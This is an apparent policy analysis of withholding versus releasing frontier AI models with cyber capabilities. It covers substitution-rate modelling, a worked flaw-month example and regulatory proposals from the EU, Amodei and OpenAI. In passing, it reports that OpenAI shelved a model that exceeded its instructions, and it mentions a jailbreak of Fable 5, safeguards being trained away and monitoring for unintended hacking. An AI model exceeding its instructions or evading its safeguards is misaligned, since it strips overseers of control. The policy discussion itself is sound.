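In Commey's model, unlike in the game, attackers do not have to wait for the developer to release the model. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ_S per year, and ordinary defenders without access find one at a rate of λ_D. Commey's main proposition is that withholding gives the attackers more time with the capability than the defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D.

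The calculation uses a discount rate, ρ, to give more weight to earlier access. A group's expected access is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where 1/λ is its average wait for a substitute. In Commey's illustrative example, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. With ρ at 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, so withholding gives attackers about two more discounted months of access than defenders.

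This does not settle whether to release the model, because the proposition ignores what each group does with it. Withholding mainly burdens defenders when several things are true:

- Sophisticated attackers can steal, copy or buy a substitute sooner than the excluded defenders can find one.
- Those attackers cause most of the harm, and few casual attackers are waiting for a public release.
- The excluded defenders would quickly turn access into patches that users install.
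- Release would cause little additional harm that nobody could reverse.

If an attacker already has an equally useful model, withholding a model takes a tool away from defenders without taking anything from that attacker. Only preventing other misuse or irreversible losses could then justify withholding it.

People disagree most about the third condition. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The slow patching of open-source software supports Papadatos, while companies such as Mozilla that repair and update their own products are closer to what Delangue describes.

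The main result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, release has added 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was least harmful and 38% when it was most harmful. Its overall share rose from 8% to 32% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often each policy would be best in practice, as Commey acknowledges, but they show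 that casual attackers matter as much as sophisticated ones.

For early access, Commey calculates the chance that a defender deploys protection before the attackers find a substitute and before the window closes:

P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the window in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ_S, the 24-week window from the game would succeed 58% of the time. If defenders took two years on average to deploy protection and attackers took three months to find a substitute, a one-year window would succeed only 11% of the time. A longer window would barely help, because the attackers would nearly always finish first.

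Commey's weakest assumption is that each group finds substitutes independently and at a constant rate. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, everyone with enough hardware gained access on the same day. A developer deciding how long to withhold a model should therefore give more weight to the expected dates of competing releases than to an average rate of finding substitutes.

### A worked example

Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer can release it to everyone immediately, or give it only to selected defenders for six months and then release it. Two groups want to exploit the flaws: a state-backed group with many other sources of flaws, and a criminal group with few. All the numbers are invented.

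| | While the developer withholds the model | After general release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state-backed group has the capability | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that the criminal group has the capability | 10% | 60% |
| Share of the original flaws that defenders patch each month | 10% | 15% |

One way to measure the danger is in flaw-months. One flaw-month is one group being able to exploit one unpatched flaw for one month. With immediate release, the number of unpatched flaws at the start of each month is 100, 85, 70, 55, 40, 25 and 10, a total of 385. On average 1.6 groups have the capability (100% plus 60%), so the total danger is 385 × 1.6 = 616 flaw-months.

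If the developer withholds the model, the number of unpatched flaws each month is 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, or 450 in total. An average of one group has the capability (90% plus 10%), so this gives 450 flaw-months. Defenders patch the remaining 40 flaws over the next three months, during which the monthly numbers add up to 75. By then 1.6 groups have the capability, which adds 75 × 1.6 = 120 flaw-months. The total is 570, so withholding reduces the danger by about 7%. Counting only the first six months would have made withholding look much better.

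Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result.

| Change to the example | Withhold for six months | Release at once | Less dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 570 | 616 | Withhold |
| Attackers already have an equally good open-weight model, with the same chances as after release | 840 | 616 | Release |
| Misuse classifiers cut the criminals' chance after release to 15% | 536 | 443 | Release |
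| Release does not speed up patching | 610 | 880 | Withhold |
| Classifiers work, but release does not speed up patching | 565 | 633 | Withhold |

In the second row, release is safer only because it speeds up patching. If the excluded defenders could work just as fast with the open-weight model, the two choices would be equally dangerous.

The example also treats both groups as equally harmful. If the state-backed group did ten times as much damage with each flaw as the other group, release would be less dangerous, at 4,081 weighted flaw-months compared with 4,890 for withholding. Withholding barely delays the state-backed group, so faster patching would matter more.

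The case for withholding a model therefore depends largely on whether wider access leads to more patches. Project Glasswing suggests that it may not for open-source projects run by volunteers, because they already receive more reports than they can handle, and this favours withholding. Companies with spare engineers could probably patch faster if they had access, which favours releasing the model behind effective classifiers or giving access to a larger group of approved defenders.

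### What a decision-maker should record

Others can later judge a decision to withhold a model only if the developer or government wrote down its expectations at the time. Commey proposes a release memorandum that covers the time horizon, the groups affected, how likely each group is to get access with and without release, and the events that would reopen the decision.

| What to record | What others could check later |
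|---|---|
| The alternatives considered, including release behind misuse classifiers | Whether a less restrictive choice would have given similar protection |
| Each attacker group's estimated chance of having a similar capability after three, six and twelve months, with and without release | Whether withholding delayed the groups that cause the most harm |
| Results for the best rival and open-weight models on the same tests, with the same budget | When the head start ended |
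| The date each defender got access, and the dates when it shipped patches and users installed them | How much protection the head start produced |
| Legitimate requests that the developer refused, and how long it took to grant exceptions | What the restriction cost defenders |
| Events that will trigger a review | Whether the developer kept a restriction after the reason for it had gone |

Commey suggests four events that would trigger a review: the release of new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protection. Kimi K3 would have triggered a review of Mythos Preview under the first, and DeepSeek's prices might have triggered one under the second.

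Publishing some of this information immediately would help attackers. The developer could instead publish a hash of the memorandum on the day of the decision and the memorandum itself after the flaws have been patched, as Anthropic promised to do with its vulnerability reports. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the estimates since the decision.

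## Who should decide: companies, governments or both

At the end of November 2026, no US law required a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. The European Commission could take a model off the EU market, and the US Commerce Department had once forced a withdrawal through export controls, on disputed legal grounds. Otherwise, the developer decided. On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed new limits within hours of each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a government agency to enforce his proposed limits, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman left enforcement open.

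### Who can lawfully stop a release

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of work. The strictest of these rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Toh and Jain note that the Act presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

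Under the EU AI Act, a developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. When a model passes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, the developer has to tell the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

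The US states of California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure instead. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes their laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. California can also fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published safety frameworks. This makes a voluntary policy partly binding, but the maximum fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value in November.

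| Authority | Power over a release | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
| US Commerce Department | Can demand an export licence, though lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model is an export | First used against an AI model on 12 June 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Cannot block a release, but can fine a developer for breaking its own framework | 1 January 2026 |
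| New York (RAISE Act) | Disclosure and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Disclosure and incident reports | 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule, unless the law sets another date |

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most reports name Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, while RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists Amazon and Microsoft. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also agreed to bring in an outside auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

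The accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to stop a release after a bad audit. It also contains no standards, as RedState noticed. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls could pass if they worked as the company designed them.

### The renamed federal centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is mainly a renamed version of an existing body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the institute's conversion into CAISI, the testing body involved in the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reviews. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake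 news'*, and the centre's current name follows that usage.

The *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is part of NIST, the federal standards agency within the Commerce Department. It describes its work as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of national security risks, and helping industry write voluntary standards. It lists no power to block, delay or withdraw a model. Its examples of risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They do not include loss of control, although OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions.

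No law permanently authorised the centre in 2025. Anthropic asked for one, according to a hearing record from the U.S. Congress (2025). Without one, a commerce secretary can change the centre's purpose, as Lutnick did that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argued that the government lacked the capacity to handle extreme risks from advanced AI, and proposed a larger centre with its own high-security computers. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let CAISI decide when to halt a model, Johnson reports. For that, Congress would have to give it many more staff as well as the legal power.

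### Proposals about release and proposals about training

Amodei's June essay was mostly about release. He compared advanced models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release after outside tests. This power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic's matching framework for Congress would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026).

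By 30 November Amodei wanted the same power to apply inside companies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* sets out Amodei's five principles, as does *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece from Hot Air. The table compares these principles with the other main proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Let the government block or reverse a release after outside tests | Release |
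| Amodei, November: risk assessment | Make developers assess a new model before training it or using it internally | Training, internal use and release |
| Amodei, November: testing and auditing | Require tests by an agency or a licensed organisation, and let the government block unacceptable risks | Training, internal use and release |
| Amodei, November: embedded evaluators | Put outsiders with employee-like access inside every leading developer | The company's work as a whole |
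| Amodei, November: speed limit | Keep a much more capable new model out of research on its successors, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Internal research |
| Amodei, November: pacing | Let an agency set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching safeguards | Training and deployment |
| Jakub Pachocki, 22 November | Agree on common measures of progress and monitoring before building more powerful systems | Development |
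| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and require proof of safeguards at each threshold | Development |
| Toh and Jain | Sort models into tiers that determine who may use them | Release |
| Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders | Ban superintelligent AI permanently | Development |

Under the speed limit, Anthropic could sell a new model on the day it finished testing, but would have to wait two or three months before using it to improve the next model. That is four to six times as long as the 14-day rule the company has adopted for itself. By contrast, a law that covered only release would let a company use a dangerous model internally indefinitely.

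The pacing principle would give an agency more discretion than the June plan would. According to Hot Air, the agency could stop models that exceeded a threshold even if they posed no imminent danger. Amodei also considered limiting computing power, but he prefers blocking models because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. The limits they propose on AI's abilities could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable themselves. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the post builds on an essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for shared measures to guide decisions about more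 powerful systems.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as one common measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

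Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two companies may test on different texts or divide the same text into different pieces, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. A limit based mainly on perplexity could also miss a model that became much better at hacking through longer reasoning or better tools. OpenAI also suggested basing the first threshold on how well people can monitor a model, which is closer to the problem it found with GPT-6 Astra.

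Amodei's plan needs an act of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January but may face resistance from the White House. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some opponents want stricter rules. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Casar, a House Democrat, as saying that laws are better than blog posts and that AI too powerful to control should be illegal.

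### Four views on who should decide

After the release of GPT-5.6, an official said the White House's formal position is that developers decide. The argument for this is that developers know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI, for example, restricted its work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. In *Sam Altman*, Constantin (2026) reports that in September Altman promised OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

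Altman and Brockman's proposal is a variation on this view. Companies would keep developing and competing, but under shared safety standards, so that a cautious company would not fall behind a careless one. OpenAI says it paused training in September without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that the post mentions no law or action by the US government. However, Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* describes OpenAI as a supporter of independent evaluations and international standards.

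Amodei replies that voluntary rules fail if even one company ignores them. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. He wants a regulator with the power to block models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, mocked this as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks had also defended the order that took Fable 5 offline, which weakens his credibility as a critic of government control.

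Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators assess models and public bodies administer access. They think developers' classification of their own models is fast but unverified, while thresholds fixed in law carry authority but are slow and crude. The evaluators would consider a model's abilities, its autonomy, the field it is for, and its use and safety record. A model would go into the highest tier that any of these factors indicated. A modestly capable model that could act for long periods without supervision might therefore face the same restrictions as a much more capable one.

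Amodei's plan also allows private evaluators to do the testing. The main difference is that Toh and Jain's public bodies would decide who may use a model, while Amodei's regulator would decide whether it may go ahead at all.

Supporters of broad access object that all these arrangements keep useful tools from defenders. Homeland Security Newswire argues that the June restrictions risked wasting a brief opportunity for the US to repair its networks before adversaries obtained similar models. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face made a related argument for open models. Others worry about power, as Jeremy Howard did when Anthropic limited help with AI research. Toh and Jain accept that open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers and spread the economic gains more widely.

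The concern about power applies particularly to withholding, because a company that keeps its strongest model to itself gains an advantage over everyone else. Amodei's limits on internal use would reduce that advantage, but rules that governed only release could increase it.

### Information and conflicts of interest

Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the strongest financial reason to interpret what they know favourably. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google with publishing risk reports that embarrass them. But he can't see how a law could require such reports in a form that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

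Evaluators who work inside a company can check more than its published reports. But under a voluntary arrangement, evaluators who don't get the access they were promised can do little except complain or leave. A legal right of access would help. The European Commission already has one, and can fine a developer that refuses to let it test a model.

Hot Air argues that Amodei's evaluators would not be independent, because Anthropic and the AI safety organisations share funders, founders and personal ties. It makes several of these claims without evidence, but the general problem is real. Few people outside the AI companies can do this work, and an evaluator who depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Amodei answers that evaluators could come from the government or need its licence. An agency could go further by assigning evaluators to companies and paying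 them from a common fee, so that no developer could choose its own.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. They buy AI systems for their armed forces and want domestic companies to win. NIST lists US dominance of international standards among CAISI's goals, and the centre is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. If Congress let it block models, the same office would both promote American AI and judge its safety. The FAA had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote aviation.

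Open weights reduce the need to trust anyone, because outside researchers can examine the model themselves, but they can't see how the developer uses stronger models internally. A safety test also covers only the version evaluators examined. Toh and Jain point out that people can later fine-tune the model, merge it with others or attach new tools, and nobody has to test the modified versions. They recommend checking before publication whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

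### Speed and legal accountability

A developer can stop a release in minutes, but it can lift the restriction just as quickly. Governments are slower, but perhaps not as slow as critics suggest, since the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 each ended within three weeks.

Testing before release will miss some problems, however long it takes, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. A regulator therefore also needs to be able to act after release. Amodei's June plan allowed this, and so does the EU's Article 93.

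Amodei would limit the regulator's power through a defined administrative process. Because Commerce explained so little in June, that process matters more than the power itself. Under a better procedure, an agency could suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but would then have to give reasons, reach a final decision by a short deadline, and defend it in court. It could still withhold technical details that would help attackers.

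A developer's published rules provide much less accountability. The company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy, and customers or victims of an attack have no obvious right to enforce them. Under the pacing principle, an agency could stop a model before any danger is imminent. It would need clear thresholds, or its decisions would be as hard to challenge as the June order was.

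Amodei would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Companies might object that they would then have to satisfy several regulators and still face lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on both points, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it covers. Liability alone is a poor safeguard against cyberattacks, because a victim may never discover which model the attacker used.

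Broad access provides the least accountability when a model's weights are open, because investigators may be unable to trace the person who removed its safeguards. The developer of a hosted model has records of requests and accounts that could serve as evidence.

### Choosing the customers

Restricting access to a model means someone must choose who gets it. Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview, while officials approved the list of recipients for GPT-5.6. Companies may favour their business partners, and officials may favour their allies.

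Amodei's June plan calls for protection against political favouritism, and requiring the government to base its decision on outside tests would help. But the regulator he proposes would mainly decide whether a model can be released. If it allowed a restricted release, someone would still have to draw up the list of who gets access. Toh and Jain's system deals with this problem more directly, because a public body would publish the conditions for each tier and users would qualify by meeting them. Small hospitals and banks could still be excluded if the conditions required a security team they could not afford.

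Opening a model to everyone removes the need for a list of approved users, but it also gives criminals the same access as defenders unless misuse classifiers stop them. Anthropic's October cyber programme is a compromise, with published tiers and separate checks for more dangerous work. A public body could take it over, and Anthropic could run the checks, with rejected applicants able to appeal to someone else.

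### Foreign and open-weight developers

Hot Air's best objection is that Amodei's law would bind only American companies. Chinese developers published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026 and are unlikely to admit Western evaluators. Hot Air also cites an index that puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, just 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. But that index is only one general ranking, and the evidence on cyber abilities suggests a longer lag of about six to seven months.

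Amodei puts the general gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur, and thinks the US has time for reasonable precautions. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would equal a third to a half of a six-month lead. The lead would shrink by less than that, because developers could continue other research and still use the new model for safety work. But the delays could add up over several generations of models if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to protect the lead, and supports three bills for that purpose.

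Companies' own policies don't bind foreign competitors. Shared industry standards would work only if those competitors joined, and OpenAI has not explained what would happen if they refused. The EU has more power over them, because the AI Act covers any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based. The Commission could order a Chinese developer to withdraw an open-weight model from the EU market, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

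Hot Air also warns that the threshold in Anthropic's draft legislation is too low. It estimates that today's leading models take around 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the proposed 10²⁵, while California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. A low threshold could burden smaller American and open-weight developers that are far from the frontier. Amodei says the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A computing threshold is easy to check before training begins, but it becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability as training methods become more efficient. It is a reasonable way to choose which models to test, provided that any decision to block a model is based on the test results.

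Supporters of broad access conclude that restrictions mostly weaken the side that obeys them, since adversaries will eventually build or steal similar models. This argument is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against giving defenders a short head start.

No American regulator can stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, so preventing this would require China's cooperation. Amodei welcomed the hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up for AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments respond to an attack, but neither would have to tell the other about a model before its release.
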